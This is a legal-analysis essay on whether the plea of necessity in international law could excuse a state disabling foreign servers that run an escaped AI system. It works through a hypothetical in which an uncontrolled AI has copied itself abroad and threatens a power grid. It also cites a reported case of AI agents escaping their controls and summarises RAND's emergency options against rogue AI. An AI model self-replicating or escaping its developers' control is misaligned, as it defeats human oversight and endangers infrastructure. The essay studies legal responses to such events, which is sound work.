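# The plea of necessity as a legal basis for disabling foreign servers that host a dangerous AI system

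## Disabling servers abroad: a worked case and the law that governs it

The plea of necessity is a defence in the international law of state responsibility. In rare cases, it lets a state escape responsibility for breaking an obligation to another state, if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Governments have raised the defence over unpaid debts and an unfinished dam on the Danube. It is an open question whether it could also cover a state that disables servers in another country because they are running a dangerous AI system. No court has ruled on a similar case, so the argument has to use a hypothetical one.

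### The worked case

In this hypothetical case, an AI system that its developer no longer controls has copied itself to 40 rented servers in one data centre in State H, owned by a company from State P. State A has evidence that the system has access to A's electricity grid and will probably shut the grid down within 72 hours. H neither caused this nor knew of it. H's government says that a court order against the servers takes five days, two days too late. The same data centre hosts H's hospital records and the payment system of another country, State T.

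A has three options:

1. remotely delete the 40 instances, meaning the running copies of the system;
2. remotely shut down the whole data centre for two days;
3. destroy the hardware.

A is the acting state and H the host state. In one respect, A's position is probably easier than it would be in reality, since every copy sits in a single building and A knows which one. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many machines and have no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The escape itself is more realistic. OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and the company now wants automatic shutdown procedures for severe cases. Such procedures presumably work best on machines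 the developer runs, and would do little about copies on servers that a third party rents out.

### What research on uncontrolled AI says of the options

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds that the literature deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention, with little on what to do once a system has escaped control. It proposes classifying catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The worked case assumes that A can still regain control. If A had reason to think that more copies existed elsewhere, deleting the 40 in this case might protect nothing, and the plea could fail on the facts alone.

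The most detailed study of emergency measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), from RAND, an American policy research institute. It examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a system that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world. "Rogue AI" here means a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. The system in H's data centre meets that definition, but the study deals with a different scale and different remedies.

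One remedy is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse over an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Another remedy is to shut down the internet, for example by targeting the root servers of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones. Nine of the twelve operators of these servers have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable system could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, not remove it. The last remedy is to release other software to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to hunt down its copies. Vermeer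 considers this more promising than the other two but highly speculative, with its own risk of losing control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable.

None of this evaluates A's options. Vermeer expressly leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and the paper is technical and does not analyse international law. Vermeer does think that where a response need not be global and the authorities can identify specific targets, measures with less collateral damage, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres, would likely be better. That favours narrow action over broad action, which is roughly the order of A's three options. It is not evidence that remote deletion would work, and A would need that evidence from its own engineers.

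Vermeer also concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis allows responses that are not available during one. For example, A and H could agree on an emergency procedure that takes hours, to replace a court order that takes five days. A would then have little need of the plea.

### When a state is responsible

International lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set out states' obligations, such as respecting other states' territory, refraining from force, and keeping treaties. Secondary rules determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what follows from the breach. Necessity is a secondary rule, so it gives A no general right to act in H and matters only once A has done something that a primary rule forbids.

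The standard text of the secondary rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. It comes from the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body that codifies and develops international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in December 2001, and courts often treat them as a guide to customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Law Commission (2007) also published a commentary on each article in its yearbook, and arguments about necessity rely on the commentary nearly as much as on the text.

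Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The obligation can come from a treaty or from custom, and any conduct that falls short of it is a breach. Attribution means treating the conduct of particular people as the state's own. If A's military or intelligence service deletes the instances, the deletion is clearly attributable to A because the service is a state organ. The same is true if A hires a private security firm, because a state also answers for people who act on its instructions. A warrant from A's own courts would not help A, because domestic law cannot make an act lawful under international law.

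Attributing the AI system's conduct to a state is much harder. The Articles attribute to a state the conduct of its organs, of people and entities with governmental powers, and of people under its direction or control, as well as conduct that it adopts as its own. Software that nobody controls does not fit any of these categories well. H never ran the system or endorsed what it was doing.

Even an attributable breach does not always lead to responsibility. The Articles list six circumstances that preclude the wrongfulness of an otherwise unlawful act: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Two of these do not apply to the worked case. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation, and A can perform its obligation towards H by leaving the servers alone. Distress concerns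 someone who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care, typically a ship's captain who enters a foreign port without permission during a storm. An official working at a desk to protect a national grid is not in that position, even if a blackout would kill people.

### What each option may breach

The obvious obligation is to respect H's sovereignty, its exclusive authority over its own territory. States disagree on when a remote operation violates it. Most NATO members treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, while the United Kingdom treats it as a guiding principle, according to a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Most states have not published a position on international law in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of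 international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 that have.

Option 1 is the hardest to classify because it leaves the machines intact and the hospital records running. Most NATO members would probably find a breach of sovereignty if an operation caused physical damage, injury or death, find none if its effects were negligible, and judge anything in between case by case. Judged by damage alone, deleting 40 copies of a program is close to negligible. But A would also be exercising powers on H's territory that belong to H's courts and police. Traditionally, a state that enforces its own decisions on foreign soil without consent violates sovereignty even if it causes no damage. A would therefore be prudent to assume that it needs a defence even for Option 1.

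Option 2 leaves less room for argument. Two days without hospital records could injure or kill patients in H, and T would lose its payment system although it is not involved. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, gives a similar example, in which a state responds to a malicious cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure that a larger region needs for communication. The response may be lawful towards one state and still breach an obligation towards another. A therefore has to justify its action separately to each state whose rights it has infringed.

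The ban on intervention fits all of the options less well. It covers coercive interference in matters that a state may decide for itself, and the example NATO members cite most is tampering with elections. A is not trying to make H change a policy. H could reply that A is overriding H's decision to go through the courts. That argument has some force, but the complaint is more naturally about sovereignty.

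Option 3 causes physical damage on H's territory and would breach H's sovereignty on almost any view. It may also count as a use of force, which would raise a separate problem because necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which international law allows no departure. The destroyed hardware would include property of a company from P, so any treaty promises by A about the treatment of P's investors might also apply.

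### Why consent, self-defence and countermeasures may fail

Consent would be the simplest answer. If H validly agrees to an operation, the operation is not wrongful towards H so long as A stays within the limits of the agreement. H has not agreed, and the court order it has offered will come after the 72 hours have run out. H's government may have emergency powers that would let it consent sooner, and A has every reason to ask. H might also consent to option 1 and refuse the others. But consent affects only the claims of the state that gives it, so H's agreement to a shutdown of the whole data centre would not affect T's complaint.

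Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack. Schaller notes that most hostile cyber operations stay below that threshold. A nationwide blackout might cross it if the consequences were grave enough, but in the worked case the blackout has not happened yet. There is also a long-running dispute over whether a non-state actor can commit an armed attack when no state is involved. Schaller thinks that a victim may defend itself against non-state attackers too. That debate grew up around armed groups, however, and neither side had in mind a program that no person directs. A right to defend itself against the system would also not automatically allow A to damage the infrastructure of H, which has attacked nobody.

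A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes against another state that has broken international law, to make it comply. Article 49 of the International Law Commission's text allows countermeasures only against the responsible state. A's best argument that H is responsible rests on due diligence, the expectation that a state will not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts. H did not know of the system before, but it does now, and on its own timetable the servers will still be running when the grid goes down. But H is acting as fast as its courts allow, and diligence ordinarily requires only reasonable effort, even if it fails. It is also uncertain whether the duty binds states in cyberspace. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO members hold that it does, while the United Kingdom and the United States hold that it does not yet.

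Even if A could show that H was in breach, the purpose of a countermeasure would have to be to induce H to comply, and A would have to choose, as far as possible, a measure that lets A resume performing its own obligations later. Destroying hardware fits that second requirement poorly. Deletion fits the first poorly, because A would be doing what H was obliged to do instead of inducing H to do it. H's breach would also give A no right to take countermeasures against T.

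Necessity becomes relevant here because it requires no wrongdoer. The peril can come from a hostile state, a criminal group or a flood, and the state that pleads necessity does not have to prove which. This is an advantage when the danger comes from an AI system. In a RAND exercise, a mock National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists proper attribution of the attack as a key need in shaping international responses. In the worked case, there may be no culprit for A to find, and A certainly could not find one within 72 hours.

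The plea is also dangerous because it lets a state infringe the rights of another that has done nothing wrong. Schaller fears that governments could use it as a pretext for interfering with foreign networks, with a high risk of escalation. According to the ILC commentary, necessity "will only rarely be available", and the wording of Article 25 reflects this.

### Article 25 and Rule 26

Article 25 begins with a prohibition. A state may not invoke necessity to excuse a breach "unless" its act meets two conditions, so the starting point is that the plea fails. The conditions are cumulative:

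- The act must be the state's only way to safeguard an essential interest, and the peril to that interest must be both grave and imminent.
- The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of any state to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

A second paragraph then adds two exclusions, which defeat the plea "in any case", even if the act meets both conditions:

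- The obligation in question itself rules out an appeal to necessity.
- The state that pleads necessity has contributed to the situation.

Each fact of the worked case bears on one of these elements. The grid and the 72 hours concern the essential interest and the peril. The five-day court order and the choice among three options help determine whether A had only one way to protect that interest. H's hospital records and T's payments concern the harm done to others. The ILC commentary requires a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, and not merely from the acting state's point of view. The last exclusion, for contributing to the situation, would matter if A had, for instance, funded the developer or ignored early signs of the escape. According to the commentary, a contribution defeats the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial" and not merely incidental.

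The second text, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), is a restatement by nineteen experts of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, led the drafting, but the Manual represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state, as CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* states. It is not binding, but legal advisers use it widely, and many would probably consult it first in a case like A's.

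No third edition of the *Tallinn Manual* appears to be out, so the 2017 wording remains current. The CCDCOE has launched a *Tallinn Manual 3.0* project and invited experts to suggest revisions in light of newer state practice. The latest dated report on its progress comes from a modest source, a set of study notes for Indian civil-service candidates. *Cyber Warfare is Outpacing Global Legal Accountability* (Choudhary, 2026) described the new edition in May 2026 as still under preparation.

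Under Rule 26 of that edition, a state "may act pursuant to the plea of necessity" against acts that pose "a grave and imminent peril, whether cyber in nature or not", to one of its essential interests, if acting is "the sole means of safeguarding it". Schaller points out that the rule differs from Article 25 in two ways. It is worded as a permission with conditions, while Article 25 is worded as a prohibition with exceptions. It also omits two of Article 25's requirements: that the act must not seriously impair the essential interests of other states, and that the acting state must not have contributed to the situation. Both appear only in the commentary, which treats them as integral parts of the rule. Schaller concludes that the two texts do not differ in substance, and that Rule 26 is stricter than it looks.

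That is right, but an official in a hurry may read the rule and skip the seven pages of commentary. If option 1 failed and option 2 was the only means left, the text of Rule 26 alone would allow A to shut down the data centre. Nothing in that text would prompt the official to ask about the hospitals in H or the payments in T, which are the facts most likely to defeat the plea under Article 25.

Schaller does not discuss a smaller difference between the two texts. Rule 26 refers to "acts" that present a peril, whereas Article 25 mentions only the peril. One could argue over whether an AI system that nobody controls performs acts in the legal sense. The difference probably matters little, because the Manual is meant to restate the law that Article 25 reflects, and under that law a natural disaster can create a state of necessity without anybody acting.

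Schaller has a more serious doubt about the customary law behind both texts. The three elements that Rule 26 spells out (an essential interest, a grave and imminent peril and a sole means) seem to Schaller to reflect custom adequately. But Schaller finds little support in state practice for the condition that protects other states' essential interests. If Schaller is right, the condition that gives H and T most of their protection also has the least support in state practice.

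## How a right of self-preservation became a narrow exception

### A natural right of states

For most of its history, necessity was much closer to a right than to the exception in Article 25. Schaller traces the idea to Alberico Gentili and Hugo Grotius, who wrote in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and to Emer de Vattel in the eighteenth. They saw the law of nations as law between equal sovereigns. Sloane (2012) writes in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* that, in their view, nobody could expect a state to keep an obligation if keeping it would end its existence as a state. Thomas Hobbes similarly held that individuals never give up the right to preserve their own lives.

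Vattel's main example is a nation without food, which may compel its neighbours to sell it their surplus at a fair price and may take the food by force if they refuse. It may also take foreigners' ships, wagons, horses and labour, but it ought to pay if it has the means. Grotius likewise let a state intercept goods on their way to its enemy if it made restitution. This version of necessity would appeal to State A because, if its survival were really at stake, it could switch off the data centre in H and pay for the damage without having to consider whether H's hospitals mattered more than its own grid.

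The survival test was hard to meet, though. Herbert Jenner, who advised the British Crown on two disputes around 1830, followed Vattel but limited the right to means indispensable to a state's safety or existence. Britain had lost on this point in the 1790s, after it seized a cargo of rice and pleaded that its people were starving. According to Buza's *The State of Necessity in International Law*, a British-American commission accepted the principle but found that Britain could have ended the shortage by offering higher prices.

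The doctrine's weakness was that it usually left each state to judge its own case. Some writers also treated necessity as something outside the law that overrides it. Poblador's *The Defense of Necessity in International Law* quotes Samuel Pufendorf's remark that necessity "hath no law" and notes that a German Chancellor said almost the same thing in 1914.

### Belgium in 1914 and Norway in 1940

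On 4 August 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Germany was in a state of necessity and that "necessity knows no law". He said that German troops had occupied Luxembourg and were perhaps already in Belgium. The Spectator (1914), which reprinted the speech, pointed out that he knew the troops had invaded Belgium that morning.

The Chancellor admitted that the occupation violated international law and that the protests of the two governments were just. He also acknowledged that France had promised to respect Belgium's neutrality for as long as Germany did. He defended the occupation on military grounds, arguing that France stood ready to invade and could wait, but Germany could not, and that a French attack on Germany's flank at the lower Rhine might have been disastrous. He promised that Germany would try to make good the wrong once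 it had reached its military goal.

*Germany and the Neutrality of Belgium* (1914), an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, lists the old and explicit obligations he was setting aside. Prussia was one of five great powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1831 and again in 1839, and the German Confederation accepted the 1839 provisions on the same day. A treaty of 1867 guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality. Germany had also ratified the 1907 Hague convention that made neutral territory inviolable, but it applied only if every belligerent was a party, and Serbia was not.

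The editorial also quoted a 1911 book in which General Friedrich von Bernhardi outlined a German offensive against France through Holland and Belgium. Bernhardi called the example purely theoretical, so it proves little by itself. But Germany invaded to carry out the Schlieffen Plan, its existing plan for war against France, according to the commentary published with *Reichstag President Johannes Kaempf, Speech on the Outbreak of War* (1914). Much of the supposed necessity therefore came from how Germany had decided to fight.

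Lawyers reacted during the war. In 1916 the American Institute of International Law declared that every nation has a right to exist, but that this right does not justify unlawful acts against "innocent and unoffending states". The jurist Charles De Visscher, quoted in *Responsibility of States for Damage Caused in Their Territory*, saw the declaration as a solemn protest against the doctrine of necessity. Taken literally, the declaration would defeat A's case, because H is an innocent state.

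At the Nuremberg trial, the defence made a related argument about Germany's invasion of Norway in April 1940, saying that Germany had been forced to act before the Allies landed there. The International Military Tribunal rejected this in its 1946 judgment. It found that Germany had planned the invasion at most to prevent an Allied occupation at some later date, not to forestall an imminent landing. The defence also argued that Germany alone could decide whether preventive action was necessary. The Tribunal answered that others must ultimately be able to investigate and judge such a claim if international law is ever to be enforced. Germany's argument was formally about self-defence, but a government that pleads necessity and accepts no outside judge is making the same claim.

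### From draft Article 33 to Article 25

After this history, the ILC kept the plea of necessity but tried to separate it from self-preservation. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who prepared the drafts as the ILC's special rapporteur, dealt with necessity in 1980, in an addendum to his eighth report. He insisted that self-preservation and necessity were "in no way identical" and that neither was simply the basis of the other.

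Because of that separation, a state could plead necessity when an "essential interest" was threatened, even if its existence was not, but it had to meet conditions that Vattel had never imposed. The International Law Commission adopted this rule on first reading in 1980, as draft Article 33.

Members and governments had doubts from the start. One member thought it indispensable to compensate the innocent state and proposed a paragraph requiring this, printed in the Commission's records just before its *1618th Meeting* (1980). The Commission instead chose a weaker separate article that left the question of compensation open. When governments discussed the draft at the United Nations later that year, one delegate agreed with Brazil that the article's negative wording, which set it apart from its neighbours, was perhaps a mistake. The delegate suspected that the Commission had put presentation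 ahead of good law, and asked what would happen if the state pleading necessity had contributed only slightly to the danger. Under the 2001 commentary, only a substantial contribution defeats the plea.

In 1990, an arbitral tribunal also expressed doubts about draft Article 33, the provision on necessity. French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, and France had agreed with New Zealand to keep two of them on a Pacific atoll for three years. France brought both home early, citing the illness of one and the pregnancy of the other. In considering France's defences, the tribunal mentioned the article's "controversial character". The remark did not affect the outcome, because the tribunal treated the medical arguments as a matter of distress, but it shows that ten years after the first reading, experienced arbitrators did not regard the article as settled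 law.

Governments were still objecting to the plea in the late 1990s. In 1998 the United Kingdom warned that it "would be open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international ..." (Lahmann 2023, *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*). Mongolia said it was difficult to weigh one state's interests against international obligations. Some scholars added that such an exception favours powerful states, which are the most likely to use it and the hardest to hold to account.

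James Crawford, the last special rapporteur on the topic, kept the article on necessity but put the plea at the "outer edge" of what international law tolerates. He said that all the circumstances precluding wrongfulness function "more as a shield than a sword". They protect a state against an accusation, but the obligation survives. If A's plea succeeded, A would have to respect H's sovereignty in full again once the danger had passed.

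Draft Article 33 of 1980 protected the essential interests of the state to which the obligation was owed. Article 25 of the 2001 text added those of the international community as a whole. The draft also excluded the plea for breaches of peremptory norms. The Commission moved that exclusion to Article 26, where it applies to all six circumstances precluding wrongfulness.

### What the wording guards against

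Lahmann reads the whole design of Article 25 as an effort to stop governments from using necessity as a political pretext. Most of the Chancellor's speech would fail under the 2001 text, though the Commission did not write it as a reply to the speech, and it is easy to overstate the match in hindsight.

Article 25 opens with a prohibition, which reverses Vattel's starting point. A government can no longer begin from a natural right and leave others to find its limits. The test of the peril is objective, so a court may review what the government believed, which rules out the argument that Germany alone could judge. The Chancellor would also have struggled to show a "grave and imminent" peril, because he relied on what a French attack might have done, although France had promised to stay out of Belgium if Germany did.

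Belgium's strongest protection would have been the condition about other states' essential interests, which had no equivalent in Vattel's doctrine. An invasion seriously impairs the victim's independence and territory, and a promise to pay later does not cure that. Germany would also have had difficulty with the exclusion for states that contributed to the situation, because its own war plan required the march through Belgium. Article 26 would bar the plea today in any event, because the prohibition of aggression is a peremptory norm. Where the laws of war apply, they exclude the plea unless a particular rule expressly allows it, according to *Necessity Defence*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook.

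A's position is better than Germany's on nearly all of these points. A did not create the danger, and deleting 40 instances would leave H's territory and independence intact. But like Germany in 1914, A would be the first judge of its own necessity, because no court would rule before the 72 hours ran out. The safeguards would therefore work only if A applied them honestly or expected somebody to check afterwards.

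### Is Article 25 customary law?

Article 25 binds states only to the extent that it reflects customary law or some other recognised source. In its 1997 judgment on the Danube dam, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, called necessity a ground "recognized by customary international law" and used draft Article 33 as the test. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took the same approach in 1999, and the ICJ referred to the article again in a 2004 advisory opinion. Arbitral tribunals that heard investors' claims over Argentina's financial crisis routinely assumed that Article 25 stated the law.

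Lahmann lists seven governments that accepted between 2019 and 2022 that the plea can apply to cyber incidents: France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Norway's statement comes closest to the worked case. In Norway's view, a state injured by a wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country may, under certain conditions, disrupt the operation even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. Sweden stressed that the plea would only rarely be available. Seven governments are few for a rule meant to bind the whole world, and they were stating a legal view in advance. Schaller, writing in 2017, knew of no state that had relied on necessity in response to a cyber incident.

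Sloane argues that the ICJ and the Commission each used the other as authority for the plea. In 1997 the ICJ examined no state practice and cited only the Commission's draft. The Commission then relied on that judgment to support the final article, and in 2004 the ICJ treated the article as custom, again without analysis. Sloane also finds the Commission's language hesitant. In its commentary, the Commission describes past cases in which the plea was accepted in principle, "or at least not rejected", by others, and then concludes that practice "on balance" supports the article.

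Sloane reads the older cases as supporting a different defence from the one in Article 25. When governments or tribunals actually discussed necessity, they nearly always asked whether the state's existence was in danger. In several environmental incidents, officials had used the word "necessary" without pleading necessity as a defence.

The clearest illustration is a dispute over a debt, which an arbitral tribunal decided in 1912. The Ottoman Empire had paid Russia a war indemnity years late, and Russia wanted interest on the delay. The tribunal accepted that the empire had been in the gravest financial difficulty while also facing insurrections and wars, but held that paying about six million francs would not have imperilled its existence. Sloane thinks the empire would probably have had a sound defence under Article 25, because its finances were plausibly an essential interest and the payment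 was hardly essential to Russia. If so, the Commission changed the outcome of cases as well as the wording of the rule. But Sloane passes quickly over the tribunal's other finding, that the empire could have borrowed the money on reasonable terms. Article 25 requires the breach to be the only way to protect the essential interest, and a loan would have been another.

Some evidence, however, supports a lower threshold than survival. In a 1939 case about Greek railway debts before the ICJ's predecessor, counsel for Belgium said that Belgium would no doubt agree in principle that a state need not pay if payment would jeopardise its essential public services. Sloane concedes that this passage might offer some support, but considers it too isolated to prove a general rule, since Greece's own counsel had argued that the existence of the state was at stake.

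Sloane's main objection is to the balancing of interests. None of the older cases required a tribunal to weigh the harm to one state against the harm to another. Sloane compares the Commission's version of necessity with the "choice of evils" defence in domestic criminal law, under which a person may commit what is normally a crime to prevent a greater harm. The classical version was closer to the view that the law no longer applies to castaways in a lifeboat, and that nobody can expect them to give up their lives. Schaller takes Sloane to have shown that the balancing requirement originated in domestic criminal law, but Sloane is more cautious and says that the drafting records contain little evidence of conscious borrowing. Ago had even warned that moving principles from individuals to states was "a dubious undertaking".

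Sloane argues that a choice of evils can work inside a country because a legislature has ranked the values at stake at least roughly, courts can review the choice, and police can enforce the result. International law has no general legislature, and its courts usually need the consent of both states to hear a case. State A would have to weigh a blackout at home against lost hospital records in H and stopped payments in T, with no agreed scale for comparing them.

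This is a good argument that the test is hard to apply, but it would not help A much in court. If the classical doctrine is still the law, A must show that the loss of its grid threatens its existence as a state, and most blackouts, even terrible ones, do not. If A could show that, H and T would lose the protection of the balancing condition. Sloane calls for a more open weighing of all the interests involved, guided by human welfare instead of the survival of states, and does not propose a return to the classical doctrine.

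Schaller stands between the two sides, accepting the plea as custom but doubting the condition that protects other states' interests. Schaller also reads the courts more narrowly than many do, noting that the ICJ never said draft Article 33 as such was custom and that in 2004 it again stopped short of a full endorsement. Norway's later statement weakens the doubt a little, because it describes necessity as temporary non-compliance with obligations "of lesser weight or urgency", which implies some weighing. One government's wording cannot settle the matter, but international courts have used the Commission's text as their test for more than two decades, so A would be unwise to plan on a court leaving the balancing condition out.

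### Escalation and the cost of strictness

Schaller considers the uncertainty itself dangerous because it makes it easier for states to act in the name of necessity without assessing the consequences for others. Cyber incidents aggravate the problem because they unfold quickly, are increasingly common, and are hard to trace to their source. If H's engineers saw programs disappearing from a data centre that also holds hospital records, they might well mistake A's rescue for an attack and respond with one of their own. Schaller therefore wants states to agree on procedures for such emergencies, including consulting and notifying the affected states, modelled on a 1969 treaty on oil spills at sea. A non-binding code of conduct could come first.

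The opposite complaint is that the conditions are already so strict that hardly any state can meet them. By Sloane's count, no international tribunal upheld a plea of necessity on the merits before the twenty-first century. Lahmann notes growing academic criticism of the strict reading of the "only way" requirement, but thinks it may matter less for cyber operations. If a defence almost never succeeds, a government in real danger has little reason to shape its conduct around it. A's officials would probably act before the grid went down whatever their lawyers told them. If they expected to lose the legal argument anyway, the law would give them less reason to delete 40 instances instead of shutting down the whole building.

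## Past cases in which states destroyed or seized foreign property

Schaller had no cyber cases to draw on in 2017, so the analysis relied on the older cases in the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25, which concern army supplies, ships, seals, oil and halibut. The best precedent for State A would be a case in which a state broke an obligation to another state, openly pleaded necessity, and had the plea accepted. Portugal's 1832 case comes closest, but its actions bore little resemblance to deleting programs on a foreign server. The cases that more closely resemble A's plan are weaker legal precedents.

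### Portugal in 1832 and Mexico in 1829

In 1832 the Portuguese government, while putting down a revolt, seized property from British residents to provision its troops, although a treaty obliged it to respect their property. Sloane recounts that the British consul general in Lisbon reported that the Viscount de Santarem claimed this right "under the plea of necessity". Herbert Jenner, the Crown's legal adviser, answered that the treaty was not so "stubborn and unbending" that it allowed no exceptions, but that the need had to be "imminent and urgent". Jenner did not decide whether Portugal's need met that standard, which depended on the facts.

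The opinion carries some weight because it went against the interests of Jenner's client, the government whose subjects had lost the property. But it was legal advice to one government, not an agreement between the two. Sloane still thinks Jenner's advice in this dispute and one other may have been the closest thing to a precedent supporting the plea of necessity until the 1990s. On Vattel's view, which Jenner followed, Portugal would still have had to pay the owners if it could afford to.

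Jenner's other opinion concerned the *Chichester*, a British ship that Mexico detained in 1829. Mexico expected a Spanish attack and had declared an embargo to keep information from reaching the Spanish squadron. Britain objected, but Jenner advised that the law of nations allowed the temporary seizure, even though it infringed the rights of others to some degree. The seizure resembles the worked case in that Mexico had no quarrel with the ship or its owners and wanted only to stop something harmful from passing through it, much as A has no quarrel with the data centre. Britain had itself seized a ship, the *Neptune*, in the rice dispute that it lost in 1797.

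Portugal took goods that were in Portugal, and Mexico detained a ship that was presumably in one of its ports. Both governments used powers they already had over people and things on their own territory, and the only question was whether they had used them against the wrong people. A has no such powers in H. The two opinions therefore support the idea that an obligation can yield in an emergency, but they do not show that a state may act on another state's territory.

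### The Caroline

In 1837, British forces entered the United States, boarded an American-owned ship, the *Caroline*, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. Sympathisers in New York had been using the ship to carry recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada, which was then under British rule. The raid caused American casualties.

The British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, defended the raid by citing the "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". President John Tyler told Congress in 1841 that the United States would never let a foreign government invade its territory to arrest lawbreakers or destroy their property, except in the most extreme necessity. In an exchange of letters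 in 1842, the two governments agreed that an overpowering necessity could suspend the duty to respect another state's territory. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, added that the suspension could last only "for the shortest possible period" and had to stay within the narrowest limits. The letters closed the incident without awarding the shipowner anything, and the governments never agreed whether the raid had met the standard.

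These letters would help A's case. The United States was at peace with Britain, and private people were using US territory to cause harm in a neighbouring country, which is roughly H's position. Even so, the United States accepted that necessity could override its sovereignty. Ashburton's limits also favour deleting 40 instances, which would be quick and affect nothing else, over A's other options. Shutting down the data centre would last two days and affect every customer in it, and destroying the hardware would be permanent.

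The *Caroline* incident is hard to use as a case of necessity because it was a military raid. Lawyers now usually cite it as a precedent for self-defence, especially against an attack that has not yet happened. The Commission treats it as a case of necessity from a time when the law on force was very different. Sloane agrees, because the law then set no general limit on going to war to which self-defence could be an exception. Sloane also notes that the ship was already ferrying men and supplies, so the raid was not anticipatory.

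This reading preserves the case as a precedent for necessity but makes it less useful today. A government that repeated the raid would have to justify it under the UN Charter, and Schaller holds that necessity provides no separate legal basis for military action. The letters still give A a source to cite for the principle that territorial sovereignty may yield, but they help less the more its operation resembles the British raid, and Option 3 resembles it most.

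The letters also set a high threshold. Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, doubted that the danger from the *Caroline* had threatened Britain's existence, and the blackout probably would not threaten A's existence either.

### Sealers and a trawler on the high seas

The next two cases concern the protection of animals in waters that belong to no state. By the early 1890s, hunters were killing so many fur seals near Russia's coast that Russia feared for the population. No treaty barred British ships from hunting there. According to Sloane, the Russian cruiser *Zabraka* seized three British sealing vessels in 1892, more than forty miles from the Commander Islands. In 1893, Russia issued a decree banning sealing within ten nautical miles of the coast and thirty of the islands, so the ships had been outside even this later zone.

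The Russian foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador, shortly before a new hunting season, of the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures" and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement. The Commission counts this as a precedent in which the essential interest was the natural environment. Sloane objects that the minister never invoked necessity as a legal defence. The minister instead suggested treating the seizures as force majeure and compared them to self-defence. Neither description fits, because Russia chose to seize the ships and had not been attacked. Britain accepted the zones only for the future, which, according to Sloane, ruled out any claim for reparations.

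Canada did something similar a century later. It believed the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which regulates fishing beyond the coastal states' zones, had failed to protect fish stocks on the Grand Banks. In 1994 it passed a law that called these stocks "threatened with extinction" and allowed urgent action against foreign ships. Canada then seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the coast, outside its zone.

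Canada said that the arrest was necessary to stop Spanish overfishing of Greenland halibut. Spain replied that it violated the NAFO treaty, to which Canada was a party, and the European Community protested in March 1995 that nothing could justify it. In April 1995 Canada and the European Community agreed that Canada would release the ship and stop applying the regulations to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, but each side kept its legal position. Spain also took Canada to the ICJ, which held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction because Canada had excluded disputes of this kind from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Canada had made that exclusion on the same day that the government put the bill before Parliament.

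The Commission writes only that necessity "was apparently an issue" in the case, and even that overstates its role. Canada did not consider the arrest wrongful, so in its own view it had nothing to excuse. Spain's written argument discussed possible justifications at length without mentioning the Commission's article on necessity. Almost any government that acts in a hurry will call its action necessary, but it makes the legal plea only if it also accepts that the action would otherwise be unlawful.

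A could take Canada's line and argue that remote deletion breaches nothing, as a government might if it shares the British view that sovereignty is only a guiding principle. It could also plead necessity as a fallback, since a state can deny a breach and still argue that any breach was excusable. But if A first raised necessity after H sued, H would probably treat the plea as an afterthought. H might also be unable to sue at all, because a state that expects to act in an emergency can arrange beforehand to keep the dispute out of court, as Canada did.

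Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, argues that the plea has a stronger pedigree than most people appreciate and a solid basis in custom, and compares it to a safety valve. Schaller doubts one of the plea's conditions but accepts the plea itself. Neither Russia nor Canada tried to show that the seals or the halibut mattered more than the interests of Britain or Spain, so these cases offer little guidance on how to weigh A's grid against H's hospitals.

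### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

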